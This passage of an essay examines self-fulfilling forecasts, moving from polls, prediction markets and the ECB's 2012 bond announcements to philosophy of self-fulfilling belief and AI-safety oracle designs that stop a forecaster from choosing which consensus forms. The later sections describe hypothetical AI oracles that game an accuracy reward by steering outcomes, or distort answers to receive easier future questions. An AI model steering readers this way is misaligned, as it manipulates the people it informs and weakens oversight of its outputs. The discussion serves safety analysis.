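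It is less clear whether polls change which party people prefer. The Conversation's *Could Labour's massive poll lead affect as well as reflect how it performs at the election?* (2024) describes a large study in several countries in which people who saw polls during simulated campaigns were no more likely to support the leading party. There is better evidence that voters favour parties that are *gaining*, and the survey experiment in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* also found this effect. This suggests that "more and more philosophers accept T" might be more persuasive than "most philosophers accept T".

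Small total effects can hide larger individual reactions because, as *Why Do People Underestimate Polling Effects?* points out, bandwagon and underdog effects partly cancel out. But the response function depends on the total. If a forecast moves equal numbers of philosophers toward and away from a view, that view's chance of winning a majority stays the same, even if many of them changed their minds.

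### Prediction markets since 2024

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a public forecast. These markets drew wide attention during the 2024 US presidential election. Prices could in principle lead donors to abandon a candidate, journalists to describe a race as over, or voters to back the favourite.

*Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) collects the evidence for such effects. The most suggestive case is Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race. On the market Polymarket, the odds that he would leave rose from about 19% before his debate with Donald Trump on June 27 to about 50% the next day, and he withdrew in July. But donors and journalists had watched the same debate as the traders. Nobody can tell how much the price contributed to his withdrawal without knowing what they would have done had the market been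 closed, and Nechepurenko calls the size of the effect an open question.

The same paper proposes an index to predict which price movements will influence people. It gives more weight to movements that last, come from one-sided trading and involve many traders. Trump's price rose by 11 cents on the dollar after the debate but was only 2 cents up four hours later, according to Tsang and Yang. After the attempt to assassinate him in July, the price rose by the same amount and stayed up. The index is only a hypothesis, because some of its inputs are estimates from verbal descriptions and the paper does not test it against donations, news coverage or votes. The paper also asserts that elites react to such forecasts far more than voters do, but it relies partly on Rothschild and Malhotra's study, which surveyed only ordinary members of the public.

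A mistake provides cleaner evidence that a forecast can influence traders. As Westwood and colleagues recount, on the night of the 2018 congressional elections the website FiveThirtyEight misinterpreted partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. The Republicans' odds on the market PredictIt then rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds jumped by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Little else could explain the jump in yields, though some traders may have misread the same partial counts themselves. Most Americans had already voted by then, so the episode can't show whether market odds change votes.

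A forecaster can also be influential without being especially accurate. Nechepurenko cites a study by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 elections. In that study, PredictIt's markets beat chance 93% of the time, Kalshi's 78%, and those of Polymarket, the most prominent platform, 67%. The platforms also often showed different odds for the same event, so people had no single number to coordinate on. A community that consulted one dominant AI would have such a number, even if other forecasters were more accurate.

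### The European Central Bank in 2012

The euro crisis provides the clearest proposed case of an announcement that moved people from one self-fulfilling expectation to another. Investors who fear that a government will default demand higher interest, which makes default more likely, while confidence in repayment lowers interest and makes repayment easier. The economist Guillermo Calvo showed in 1988 that either expectation can prove correct for the same government with the same debts.

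In July 2012 the yield on Spain's ten-year bonds rose above 7%, and investors worried that countries might leave the euro. On July 26 Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said the bank was "ready to do whatever it takes to preserve the euro", and added "it will be enough". On August 2 the bank announced it might buy government bonds. On September 6 it gave the terms: it would buy bonds with up to three years left to run, with no preset limit, provided the country had accepted a rescue programme.

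Carlo Altavilla, Domenico Giannone and Michele Lenza examined how yields moved around these announcements, allowing for other economic news. They estimated that the announcements left German and French yields roughly unchanged but lowered two-year yields in Italy and Spain by about two percentage points, even though the ECB never bought any bonds under the scheme.

Draghi said in September that large parts of the euro area were in a "bad equilibrium". Paul De Grauwe and Yuemei Ji defended this view in 2013, finding that yields in the weaker countries had risen further than the countries' debts could explain. After the announcements, yields fell most where they had been highest, even though debts were still growing relative to the economy.

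Luigi Bocola and Alessandro Dovis concluded in a 2019 study that self-fulfilling fears accounted for only a modest part of Italy's extra borrowing costs. They based this on the path of yields and the length of Italy's loans. A government that fears investors will suddenly refuse to renew its loans should borrow for longer periods, so that fewer loans come due at once, but Italy had moved towards shorter ones.

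A promise to support a country's bonds makes them safer, so yields should fall even if only one equilibrium ever existed. The fall in yields therefore cannot settle whether there was more than one. The fact that the ECB bought no bonds is better evidence of a panic that ended once people stopped expecting it, but the same thing would have happened if investors had valued the ECB's promise as insurance and the disaster it covered never came.

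### Forecasting and committing

Even if there were two equilibria, the ECB did more than announce one of them. Let p be the chance of repayment that investors expect. A forecast selects one of the points where the response curve crosses the diagonal, but leaves the curve unchanged. A credible promise to buy bonds changes the curve, because it makes repayment more likely even when investors are pessimistic. If the promise is strong enough, the low crossing disappears, as it did for the philosophers when the toss-up level fell to 0.36. The ECB could make such a promise because it can create euros, and it could cite a legal mandate, which the AI lacks.

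Jeffrey Campbell, Charles Evans and colleagues named the two kinds of statement in a 2012 study of the US Federal Reserve. A "Delphic" statement, named after the oracle, forecasts the economy and what the central bank will probably do about it. An "Odyssean" statement binds the bank to a future action, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. Draghi's remark contained both, since "whatever it takes" was a promise and "it will be enough" was a forecast. The promise gave investors reason to believe the forecast.

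The same words can have opposite effects depending on how people interpret them. In August 2011 the Federal Reserve said that economic conditions were likely to justify exceptionally low interest rates at least until mid-2013. This should encourage firms to invest if they read it as a promise of cheap credit, but discourage them if they read it as a forecast of two more bad years. Campbell and colleagues found that when the Federal Reserve unexpectedly signalled lower rates, private forecasters tended to predict higher unemployment, as though they had heard bad news.

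An AI's forecast that philosophers will accept T is Delphic, since the AI cannot promise to make up any shortfall in support. Its position would be closer to the ECB's if it also refereed papers or ranked job applicants and announced that it would favour T's supporters. The 2012 case is therefore weak evidence that a forecast alone can determine which consensus forms.

### How much room philosophers leave

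David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers about their views in 2009 and 2020 through the website PhilPapers. In 2009, 931 philosophers at 99 leading departments answered, and in 2020, 1,785 philosophers at a wider range of institutions did. The table shows the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each of four well-known views.

| View | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Free will is compatible with determinism | 59 | 59 |
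| There are moral facts (moral realism) | 56 | 62 |
| The mind is physical | 56 | 52 |
| God does not exist | 73 | 67 |

These changes are small for eleven years, and some may be due to changes in who took part. The first survey's results were published, so a strong bandwagon effect should have enlarged the majorities it reported. One grew, one stayed the same and two shrank. This is only a rough test, since nobody knows how opinions would have changed had the results stayed private.

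The four changes have a typical size of just under 5 points. If opinion drifts at random at that rate, the uncertainty over 24 years is about 7 points. By the rule given earlier, several forecasts could each come true only if a forecast's effect exceeded 2.5 times that, or about 17 points. Rothschild and Malhotra's average effect, extrapolated over the full range from 0% to 100%, would be about 14 points, and their effect for free trade about 22. These figures suggest that a forecast about philosophers would be near the threshold if its effect lasted for decades, but the comparison is crude because the participants heard about present support and answered immediately.

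The contest also has to be close for a forecast to decide it. In 2020 about 27% of philosophers favoured the "A-theory", on which time really passes, and 38% favoured its main rival. A forecast that the A-theory will win a majority would have to raise its support by more than 20 points, so the only forecast likely to come true is that it will not. A forecast could much more plausibly decide whether most philosophers think the mind is physical, since 52% favoured that view.

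A trusted forecast would have more room to change philosophers' beliefs about each other's views than to change the views themselves. In 2009 Bourget and Chalmers also asked philosophers to guess the survey's results, and concluded that philosophers have quite inaccurate beliefs about how common different views are in their profession. Many would therefore learn something from a forecast, as the Norwegians did when polls showed them how popular compulsory vaccination really was. The Norwegians' own views changed much less than their beliefs about what others thought.

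Philosophers without a firm view are the most likely to follow a prediction. On the question about time, 58% of those who answered in 2009 chose neither theory, and many said they didn't know the issue well enough.

### Where field records and experiments disagree

The field records show larger effects on turnout than the surveys do. Voting takes more effort than telling a researcher that one will vote. The French voters also knew the result with near certainty, which is a stronger reason to stay home than a forecast that might be wrong.

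Opinion moved more in the laboratory experiment by Macy and colleagues, where the parties often swapped sides between parallel worlds, than it did in response to the Norwegian polls. The choice of issues probably explains much of the difference, since Macy and colleagues picked unfamiliar ones and the Norwegian researchers picked two that were in the news. Macy's participants also learned which *party* agreed with a statement, which matters more to many people than what the public as a whole thinks.

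Researchers can also rarely compare the effects of opposite forecasts in the field, because a real election or debt crisis happens only once. The French reform lets them compare what happened with and without an accurate exit poll, but it doesn't show how voters in any territory would have acted if they had heard that the other candidate had won.

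## Whether forecasting becomes choosing

Suppose the steep curve describes philosophers correctly, the AI knows it, and somebody wants a single forecast. Forecasts of 3.5%, 40% and 98.7% would each come true. One can argue in four steps that the AI is then no longer forecasting.

1. The evidence about philosophers and their reactions fixes the set of self-fulfilling forecasts.
2. Each forecast in the set would be correct if the AI announced it.
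3. So the evidence cannot favour one of them over the others.
4. So something other than evidence settles which forecast the AI announces, and whatever settles it is a choice.

On this argument, which I'll call the collapse argument, the difference between forecasting and choosing collapses whenever several forecasts would come true.

Philosophers have long discussed a one-person version of this problem. Langton (2004), in *Intention as Faith*, quotes William James's example of a climber in the Alps whose only escape is a terrible leap. If he is confident, he jumps well and lives, but if he doubts himself, he hesitates until he is exhausted, and falls. James wrote, "Believe, and you shall be right, for you shall save yourself", but the doubter is right too. Either belief is self-fulfilling, meaning that holding it makes it true. The climber knows which belief to hope for because one of them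 saves his life, whereas the AI's evidence about philosophers doesn't show so clearly which consensus to hope for.

### What the evidence settles

The evidence determines which forecasts are self-fulfilling only if it determines the response function, and a real AI would be unsure of that function. Suppose it gives even odds to the steep curve (coefficient 8) and the gentle one (coefficient 3). After any announcement, its own probability of a majority for T is the average of the two curves at the announced figure. That average equals the announced figure only at about 87%, so this is the only forecast the AI could announce and still believe afterwards. If it thought the steep curve 60% likely, there would be three such forecasts again. An AI that knows less about its readers can therefore have fewer honest forecasts to choose from.

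Each forecast would be correct by definition, but the 40% forecast is fragile because a small error in how readers remember the figure would grow as they reacted. Evidence about how news gets garbled can therefore count against announcing 40%. It hardly helps with the choice between 3.5% and 98.7%, since both survive small errors.

### Believing ahead of the evidence

Most of the philosophical dispute concerns the claim that evidence cannot favour one self-fulfilling belief over another. Paul Grice thought a person could not reach such a belief from evidence. *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief* (Antill, 2016) quotes a passage in which Grice supposes that his going to London depends on his accepting that he will go. Good evidence that he will go would have to include his accepting it, so he would need the belief before he could have the evidence for it, although other people could easily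 predict his trip.

Antill tests this with a millionaire who offers you a million dollars if you believe that you will be a millionaire. You don't believe it yet, so by Grice's reasoning your evidence suggests that you won't be one. Antill replies that this treats reasoning as if it took in all the evidence at the start and ignored anything that happened along the way. But whether you get the money depends on what you believe when you finish reasoning. To find out whether you will be rich, you must find out whether you now believe you will be. People normally find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true, which leads back to whether you will be rich. Antill concludes that the evidence doesn't support belief, disbelief or suspending judgment.

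David Velleman saw this gap as a kind of freedom. He thought that decisions are self-fulfilling beliefs about what one will do. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (Fernandes 2016) explains the view with the example of Tamsin, who is wondering whether to go to bed or stay up reading. Velleman supposes that people want to know what they are doing, which gives them an extra motive to do what they expect to do. If Tamsin is almost equally inclined towards both options, believing that she will take one is enough to make her take it. She can therefore make either of two incompatible predictions and be sure of being right, which Velleman called epistemic freedom.

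Velleman's example closest to the AI's case is a doctor who predicts where a nurse will take a patient. Velleman argued that even if the doctor has conclusive evidence of where the nurse will go, the doctor may predict a different destination, within reason, because the nurse will go wherever he predicts. But the nurse presumably complies because the doctor is in charge, so the prediction works as an order. Philosophers would follow the AI's forecast only if they took it for a report about the future, so its influence would be harder to see.

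Fernandes rejects Velleman's inference from "this belief would be justified once I held it" to "I am justified in forming it". In a variant of an example by Langton, a boy named Carlo has noticed that whenever he believes he will get a certain present, he gets it. His mother finds out what he expects and buys it. If Carlo comes to believe that he will get a toy bear, he will be right. But before he forms any belief, he has no more evidence for a bear than for a train, even if he learns that his mother buys whatever he expects. Fernandes adds that the freedom Velleman describes is only useful to someone who can already form beliefs at will, and people generally can't.

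Velleman argued that rules of evidence exist to help us reach true beliefs, so they shouldn't forbid a belief that would be true once we formed it. Antill answers that acquiring a true belief is different from believing what is true. The person who receives the millionaire's offer is sure to acquire a true belief whichever way she makes up her mind, but she can't learn from this whether she will be rich. Similarly, a developer who rewards accuracy is scoring whether the AI turned out to be right, but the person who asked about 2050 wanted to know which future was coming.

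Antill nevertheless thinks that the right belief in these cases is whichever would be best if true. A hungry child whose confidence prompts her parents to feed her should believe that she will be fed. This sounds like wishful thinking, and Antill defends it by distinguishing two kinds of reason for a belief. A *pragmatic* reason is that it would be good to have the belief, as when somebody pays you to believe that pigs can fly. An *optimistic* reason is that it would be good for the belief to be true. Antill accepts only optimistic reasons, and only where the believer controls the outcome, because there the believer can decide what will be true and so come to know it.

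The AI would get a better score from a more predictable future, which gives it a pragmatic reason to announce 98.7%. An optimistic reason would have to concern what is good about a community that accepts T. Because Antill's position treats a self-fulfilling belief as a decision about what will happen, it supports the collapse argument. The position is most persuasive when the believer is deciding about her own life, or when the good outcome is as obvious as a child getting dinner. An AI would be deciding what other people come to think about a question on which they disagree.

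### Keeping to the evidence

Some philosophers think that evidence does favour one self-fulfilling belief over another. Marxen, in *On the Epistemic Rationality and Significance of Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, starts with the example of a toothbrush. You have good evidence that you will use yours again, since it isn't due for replacement for another month. You also know that if you firmly believed you would never use it again, you would throw it away and be proved right. Believing that you will never use it again still seems irrational.

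Marxen's explanation is that if it is rational to believe something, it is rational to act as though it is probably true. In one example, Friedrich rarely has terrible workdays, but he has one whenever he firmly believes that he will, and he then needs to see his therapist during the next day's lunch break. If it were rational for him to believe that today will be terrible, it would be rational to cancel tomorrow's lunch with his in-laws and buy them an expensive gift to apologise. That would be absurd, since he has only a 5% chance of a terrible day. Yet some prominent theories that judge beliefs by their expected accuracy imply that he should believe today will be terrible, if he is 99% likely to be right after believing it and 96% likely to be right after rejecting it. Marxen concludes that rational belief is a guide to true propositions rather than to true beliefs.

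The principle is sensible when applied to an AI that has not yet answered. Suppose its past behaviour makes it 95% likely to announce 3.5% and 5% likely to announce 98.7%. The chance of a majority for T is then about 8%. A foundation deciding today whether to fund research that assumes T should use that figure, even though 98.7% would come true if the AI announced it. But Marxen's argument covers only propositions that are improbable beforehand. If the AI were equally likely to make either announcement, the chance would be 51%, and the argument would not apply. The argument also gives the AI no reason to avoid announcing 98.7%, because that announcement would change the odds the foundation relied on.

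A more radical reply is that rational belief means tracking truths that don't depend on one's own mind. The rules of evidence would then not apply to self-fulfilling beliefs, so these beliefs could not show that the rules permit opposite beliefs. This defends the rules but doesn't help the AI choose, because the evidence still doesn't determine which belief to adopt.

Tal and Silva, in *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact*, ask what evidentialists can recommend about self-fulfilling beliefs. Evidentialists hold that people should believe only what their current evidence supports. On one version of the view, a person considering two opposite self-fulfilling beliefs may adopt only the one that the evidence available beforehand favours, and should suspend judgment if it favours neither. But in the cases Tal and Silva discuss, the proposition is true only if the person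 believes it, so suspending judgment makes it false and the person must then disbelieve it. They see it as a drawback that people following this version would have to adopt an attitude they know they must give up at once. They also consider a version that permits believing anything one is in a position to know, which would allow either of the two opposite beliefs. They don't settle which version is best.

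Suspending judgment is even more awkward for a public forecaster, because the two seemingly neutral ways to do it can lead to opposite consensuses. If philosophers start out expecting a 30% chance, staying silent leads to 3.5%, while forecasting 50% leads, after further corrections, to 98.7%.

An evidentialist might also recommend 3.5% because T would lose if the AI said nothing. But that evidence is about what would happen without a forecast, and it doesn't show that 98.7% would be wrong if the AI announced it. Basing the announcement on what would happen without one is a policy, and somebody would have to adopt it for reasons other than accuracy.

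### What the AI believes and what it announces

These arguments are about belief, whereas a public forecast is an act. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) distinguishes predicting that you will lose a match from deciding to throw it. Your opponent's skill bears on whether you *will* lose, and your wish to save your strength bears on whether *to* lose. The AI likewise has to consider both what the 2050 survey will find and what to announce. An honest forecaster normally works out what will happen and then announces it. When several forecasts would come true, the AI can't do this, because what will happen depends on what it announces.

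It fails even if the AI has a sound private belief. Suppose the AI thinks it is 90% likely to announce 98.7% and 10% likely to announce 3.5%. Its private probability of a majority for T should then be 89%. But if it published 89%, the chance would become 97%. To be accurate, it has to work out what each possible announcement would lead to, and it then finds three that would be correct.

Separating the belief from the announcement also removes Grice's difficulty. The AI can first decide to announce 98.7%. Its decision, together with what it knows about its readers, then gives it ordinary evidence that T will probably win. It can therefore publish the forecast without lying, believing anything ahead of the evidence, or being able to believe at will. The collapse argument still applies to the AI despite the strongest objections to Velleman, because the AI's evidence can support a single private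 belief about 2050 without determining which forecast it should publish.

### Predicting one's own announcement

The AI might try to avoid the choice by predicting its own answer. Suppose its developers put the question to 1,000 sealed copies of it, and 990 announced 98.7%. The AI then has strong evidence that it will announce 98.7% too, and therefore that T will win. It could report this as an ordinary finding.

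White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* explains why this doesn't work. It discusses an argument by Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, which Levi summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". If you are deciding whether to get up, the fact that you will probably stay in bed is no reason either way. You can make the prediction false by deciding to get up. Similarly, the copies' behaviour is no reason for the AI to follow them. If 990 copies had announced 3.5%, reasoning from their behaviour would have led the AI to announce 3.5% too.

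Levi went further and held that people cannot treat an option as open while assigning a probability to their choosing it. James Joyce and Alan Hájek argue that they can. Fernandes defends a weaker version of Levi's view, which requires only that people regard each option as a serious possibility. On any view that requires this kind of ignorance, an AI certain of its own answer would have nothing left to deliberate about, and one might infer that it was not choosing.

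Hieronymi argues that you can be certain what you will do and still have to decide to do it. Suppose a friend who knows you well tells you that you will adopt a child, and you trust her completely. You may still have to think it through, and as you come to see the reasons she expected you to see, you become more confident that she was right. For Hieronymi, deciding is pointless when the outcome doesn't depend on your decision, even if the outcome is uncertain. For example, someone with a genetic condition that has a 30% chance of becoming fatal, whatever they do, has nothing to decide.

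This seems the better view of the AI. If it announces 98.7% because it has compared the possible announcements, it has still made that comparison even when a developer can predict the result. It would have announced something different if the comparison had come out differently.

The opposite view would also provide a convenient excuse. White describes a friend who comes into money and says he will probably gamble it away, as though he had no choice in the matter. White calls this a kind of bad faith, Jean-Paul Sartre's term for a failure to take responsibility for oneself. A company could do the same by saying that its system had only foreseen the consensus, when the system's announcement determined which consensus came about.

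White points out that predictions about one's *later* choices can be relevant to what one should choose now. If you know that you will say something cruel once your mother is on the phone, you may have good reason not to call her. An AI may likewise take later forecasts into account. If its successors are sure to announce 98.7% every year until 2050, a forecast of 3.5% today will probably turn out wrong, however philosophers react to it at first.

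The same point applies to many conversations at once. A chatbot answers many people separately about T, and a single answer barely affects the survey. If all its other answers are 98.7%, then 98.7% is the only accurate answer to the next person who asks. The AI is simply forecasting in any one conversation. The choice is in the general pattern of its answers, which depends on how its developers trained it. This is more complicated if copies of the AI reason alike, because a copy that changes its mind in one conversation may expect the others to change theirs too.

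### Whether a fixed rule chooses

Suppose the developers replace the AI's judgment with a short program that finds a self-fulfilling forecast. The program starts with a number and repeatedly adjusts it for readers' reactions until it stops changing. Starting at 50% leads to a forecast of 98.7%, while starting at 30% leads to 3.5%. The starting number therefore determines what most philosophers will think, and the programmer may have chosen 50% only because it was in the middle.

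Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe an insomniac in a similar position. He believes that he won't fall asleep, this belief keeps him awake, and he knows that it does. We wouldn't say that he intends to stay awake, since he doesn't hold the belief out of a desire to stay awake.

The last step of the collapse argument is therefore unjustified. If evidence doesn't settle which forecast the AI announces, something else does, but that could be an accident. The argument shows that there must be a selection rule, in a broad sense that includes defaulting to a midpoint nobody thought about.

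The rule becomes a person's choice when they could change it and have reasons that bear on whether to do so. On Hieronymi's account, to decide is to settle whether to do something, using the reasons one takes to count for or against it. The programmer who typed 0.50 without knowing what it would do decided only where to start a search. Once a colleague points out that starting at 0.30 would produce the opposite consensus, keeping 0.50 becomes a decision about the consensus.

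A program that only runs the search doesn't weigh anything, so any choice belongs to the people who wrote or kept it. But if the AI compares a future in which most philosophers accept T with one in which most reject it, and announces the forecast that leads to the one it rates higher, it does what Hieronymi describes, at least outwardly. Its developers have also chosen how it makes such comparisons, so the AI and its developers can both bear some responsibility for the result, as an employee and a company can.

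Even if training fixed the AI's behaviour, the AI may still have had alternatives in the relevant sense. In the lecture notes *Free Will XV*, Holton quotes Velleman's distinction between a future that is causally open and one that is epistemically open. The future is causally open if the present state of the world and the laws of nature don't determine it. It is epistemically open if they don't determine how one must describe it to be correct. A computer program whose output is fully determined can still face an epistemically open future, because a different output would have been correct too. People who believe that physical causes determine human decisions don't usually conclude that nobody makes choices.

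### Where the collapse stops

An AI with several correct forecasts to choose from has much less power than someone who could decree what philosophers will think, because it can choose only among those forecasts. If it announced a 70% chance of a majority, the chance would become 88%, and the forecast would be wrong. Finding the few figures that work requires ordinary forecasting skill, and an AI that misjudged its readers would fail.

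With the gentle curve, 64% is the only forecast that would come true, so the collapse argument doesn't apply. The AI may still influence philosophers, since its announcement can bring their expectations to 64% sooner. It can also refuse to answer, or lie. But if it answers accurately, it can't choose which consensus comes true. This may be usual for questions like whether time really passes, where one side starts far short of a majority.

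Sometimes no forecast is correct. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a hypothetical machine that predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy as long as they don't see its predictions. Bob, a rebel, does something if the machine gives it a chance below 50%, and otherwise doesn't. Once he sees the prediction, the machine can't be right about him. If a whole community behaved like Bob, a forecaster could only choose which wrong forecast to give, or give none.

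As philosophers become more favourable to T, the AI still has a choice between two very different consensuses until the low self-fulfilling forecast disappears. On the steep curve, this happens when the toss-up level has fallen to about 0.37. By then the low forecast has risen only to about 15%, while the high one is above 99%.

An AI can therefore be wrong about whether it is choosing. Suppose the true toss-up level is 0.38, but the AI estimates 0.36. It calculates that only a forecast of 99.4% would come true. It announces that figure in good faith, and the actual chance is 99.3%. A forecast of about 9% would also have come true, but the 2050 survey could not reveal this, because it would find the majority the AI had predicted.

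## Rules that take the choice away from the forecaster

A developer could try to design an AI so that it never has to choose between consensuses. AI safety researchers have worked on this problem for oracles, systems that only answer questions. Some of their designs change the question so that it has only one correct answer. Others accept that any of several answers would come true if the AI gave it, and set a rule in advance for picking one.

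### Forecasts that nobody reads

A counterfactual forecast gives the chance that an event would happen if nobody saw the forecast. It has only one correct value, however strongly people would have reacted to it. Training a system to give such forecasts is difficult when people read nearly all of its answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, solve this by hiding a small, randomly chosen share of the AI's answers. When an answer is hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the AI by a proper scoring rule. If people see the answer, the AI gets no reward, whatever happens. It therefore has nothing to gain from influencing its readers, and it maximizes its expected reward by reporting the probability of the event given that its answer stays hidden.

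The method also works without rewards. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) explains that a system that only learns to continue sequences can give counterfactual forecasts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only in the imagined world the AI plans in, so no real user has to go without an answer. In the original design, feedback on a hidden forecast about 2050 would come too late to train the AI, so the developer would have to train it on panels that report quickly and hope that the behavior carried over to long-range forecasts.

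Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The accurate public forecast for that company was 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones.

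Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that people who read a counterfactual forecast are not in the situation it describes, and knew they wouldn't be when they asked for it. How much this matters for the philosophers depends on whether their expectations would have settled by 2050. If those expectations start at 30% and have time to settle, T's chance without a forecast is 3.5%, which is a fixed point, so the forecast stays correct after publication. If they don't have time to settle and the chance without a forecast is 30%, publishing that figure lowers it to 23%.

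An inaccurate answer can still be useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future risks want warnings they can act on to prevent the predicted harm, which would make the prediction false. Somebody might also want to know where philosophers were heading before any AI influenced them.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) puts the assumption into the question instead. A user asks for the probability of an event supposing that the AI's output has no influence, for example because someone deletes it at once. The aim is to prevent even a purely predictive AI from choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts. But if the supposition contradicts the training data, the probability becomes zero divided by zero, and every answer is equally correct. A question that supposes nobody has ever read an AI's forecast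 might fail in this way if the training data show people quoting such forecasts, and the AI could then choose its answer again.

One proposal is to run a second copy of the AI to judge whether revealing the answer would do harm. The second copy can't change the answer, so the only options are to publish it or withhold it. For philosophers who start at 30%, withholding it leads to the low consensus.

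Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a second design, which lets people see every answer but restricts the AI to a short list of harmless ones. This rules out long manipulative messages, but even a one-word answer can determine which consensus forms. Suppose the AI may only answer "yes" or "no" to whether T will win a majority, and philosophers treat these as forecasts of 100% and 0%. "Yes" would be right 98.8% of the time and "no" 97.3%. An AI rewarded for being right would answer "yes", though T would probably have lost if the AI had stayed silent. They recommend the design only where publishing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. They warn that otherwise the AI is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it".

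### Other forecasters bring the fixed points back

Hiding one AI's answer does little if people can get an answer elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn users not to ask a second oracle a question whose answer was hidden. If the first oracle expected this, it would predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, think users would probably do it anyway, by rephrasing a question until they got a reply.

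They also describe two companies that each own a counterfactual forecaster. Each system predicts what would happen if its own answer stayed hidden but people read its rival's. Suppose philosophers on the steep curve consult two such systems, A and B. If B is going to announce 50%, A predicts how philosophers would respond to that figure alone and announces 60%. B then does the same with A's figure and announces 77%. The forecasts keep rising until they reach 98.7%. If B had started at 30%, they would have fallen to 3.5%. Together, the systems carry out the repeated reaction that each was supposed to ignore, even though neither is rewarded for influencing people.

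The developers could avoid this by hiding both answers to the same question at the same time, but competitors would have to cooperate. The problem can also arise before the second forecaster exists. Rubi and Johannes imagine an AI that predicts a world without itself. Because the AI has just received an important question, it infers that people in that world would build another oracle and ask it instead. That oracle would reason in the same way.

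*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* argues that even an AI that has no model of itself may, if it treats some other predictor as always right, keep revising its picture of the future until that predictor's forecast and the outcome agree. The post suggests asking the AI what would happen if people ignored all such predictors, present and future. Rubi and Johannes doubt that anyone knows how to train an AI to answer this, because there are no real cases in which such predictors are impossible. The answer might also be of little use, because philosophers already consult AI systems, and a forecast for a 2050 without any AI influence would describe a community that no longer exists.

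### A forecaster that cannot see its own influence

Rubi and Johannes would prefer what they call a consequence-blind forecaster, which ignores every connection between its answer and the rest of the world. Because it treats the world as fixed, it sees only one correct answer.

A counterfactual forecaster need not be blind in this sense. Rubi and Johannes compare it to a person whose friends ask whether Harry Potter could beat Superman. The question is about fiction, but the person may choose an answer to impress them. Likewise, an AI asked about a world where nobody reads its forecasts could distort today's answer so that people ask it easier questions tomorrow.

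Blindness doesn't remove the fixed points either. A blind forecaster may know that philosophers consult a widely trusted AI but not recognise that it is that AI. To predict the survey results, it must predict what the trusted AI will announce, but the trusted AI is also trying to predict what the trusted AI will announce, and so on. If this reasoning settles on an answer, that answer is a fixed point, but nobody can tell in advance which one it will be.

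In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson analyse a similar system, which adjusts its forecast to match its beliefs about the world but never in order to change those beliefs. This system also seeks performative stability, so it can settle only at a fixed point, and which one depends on where and how it searches. They think the safest oracle would forecast only things it can't influence.

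The AI can avoid endless modelling by assuming that a simple stand-in will make the public forecast. Rubi and Johannes suggest this but don't specify which stand-in to use. On the steep curve, a stand-in that always announces 50% leads the AI to announce 60%, and one that always announces 30% leads it to announce 23%. Neither forecast is accurate once people read it, because announcing 60% results in 77% and announcing 23% results in 15%. The developer's choice of stand-in therefore determines which side of the boundary philosophers end up on.

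A larger difficulty is that nobody knows how to train an AI to be blind, since blind and sighted systems fit past data equally well. Rubi and Johannes see one reason for optimism, though they don't test it. They suggest that training may favour an AI that simply reports its probabilities, because maximising its score would take the extra step of calculating which announcement would score best.

### Separating the prediction from the announcement

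In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) accept that a question may have several answers that would each be correct if published, and they try to keep the part of the system that learns from choosing among them. That part, the predictor, estimates probabilities, while a separate layer of code called the scaffold determines what to release.

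The predictor learns from a fixed body of data. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from its initial assumptions and that data. Developers must not reward it, update it or choose between versions of it based on the effects of its answers. If philosophers later react to a forecast, their reaction can enter a future system's training data as an ordinary observation, but it can't be used to reward the present one.

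The predictor can still answer questions about the effects of a forecast. It treats an announcement as an intervention, something that someone does to the world, rather than as a clue about what the world is already like. The scaffold can therefore ask it what would follow from each possible announcement, and look for a figure q that satisfies

q = Q(majority for T, if the system announces q)

where Q is the predictor's probability. If the predictor knows the philosophers' response function, this is the familiar condition R(q) = q. The forecasts of 3.5%, 40% and 98.7% all satisfy it.

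To choose among them, the scaffold has to follow explicit criteria that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues name several acceptable ones:

- the predictor's training objective and its calibration on the fixed data;
- the candidate's remaining error in the equation above;
- results on a fixed set of tests;
- the predicted chance of a harmful event, with a preference for the safer candidate.

If no figure satisfies the equation, the scaffold can release one that comes close.

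In the philosophers' case, most of these criteria can't decide between the three forecasts. All three satisfy the equation, and the same predictor produces them, so its calibration and test results can't favour one. The only remaining criterion is predicted harm. The designers specify what counts as harm, which Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult normative question and don't resolve.

The designers' definition of harm also determines which forecasts the scaffold withholds. The scaffold compares releasing a forecast with staying silent, and withholds it if release would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by at least a set amount. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) Suppose philosophers would settle at 3.5% if the AI were silent. If the designers define a majority for T as the harm, announcing 98.7% raises its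 log-odds by about 7.6. That is a very large increase, so the scaffold withholds the forecast unless the threshold is even higher. If they define T's failure as the harm, announcing 98.7% makes harm less likely, and the scaffold ranks it above announcing 3.5%. The rule also assumes that silence is the cautious option. That is reasonable when a forecast might help someone commit a crime, but silence about T also leads to a particular consensus.

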